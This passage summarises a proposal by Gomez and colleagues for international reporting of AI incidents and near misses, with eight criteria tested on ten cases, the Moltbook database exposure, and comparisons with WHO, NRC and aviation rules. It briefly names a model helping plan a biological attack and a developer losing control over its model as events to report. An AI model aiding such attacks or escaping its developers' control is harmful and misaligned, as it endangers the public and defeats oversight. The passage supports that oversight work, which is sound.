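The harm can also happen where the developer can't see it. A company may discover that its model helped somebody plan a biological attack but not know what the person did next. Gomez and colleagues therefore want some events reported immediately, including assistance with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model, and a developer's loss of control over its model. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

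Their own proposal has eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, including one for near misses. They tried it on ten cases. Five warranted a full response, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three warranted neither. One of the alerts was for Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database containing 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was low, but it could have been severe if criminals had found the database first.

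The proposal can still miss precursors. It excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That makes sense for a rule that triggers an international response, but someone estimating the risk of AI-assisted attacks would want to keep the case until the facts were clear. Ten cases are also too few to estimate what share of precursors the current laws miss, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have classified some of them differently.

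A broader duty to report would produce many trivial reports, but the NRC's experience suggests they would be manageable. Its programme received 165 reports in 2024 and dropped 85% in a first screening. AI developers may be less willing to cooperate, since they see most of the warning signs and have the least incentive to disclose them. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require reports of near misses. In aviation, international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, which gives people less reason to hide them.
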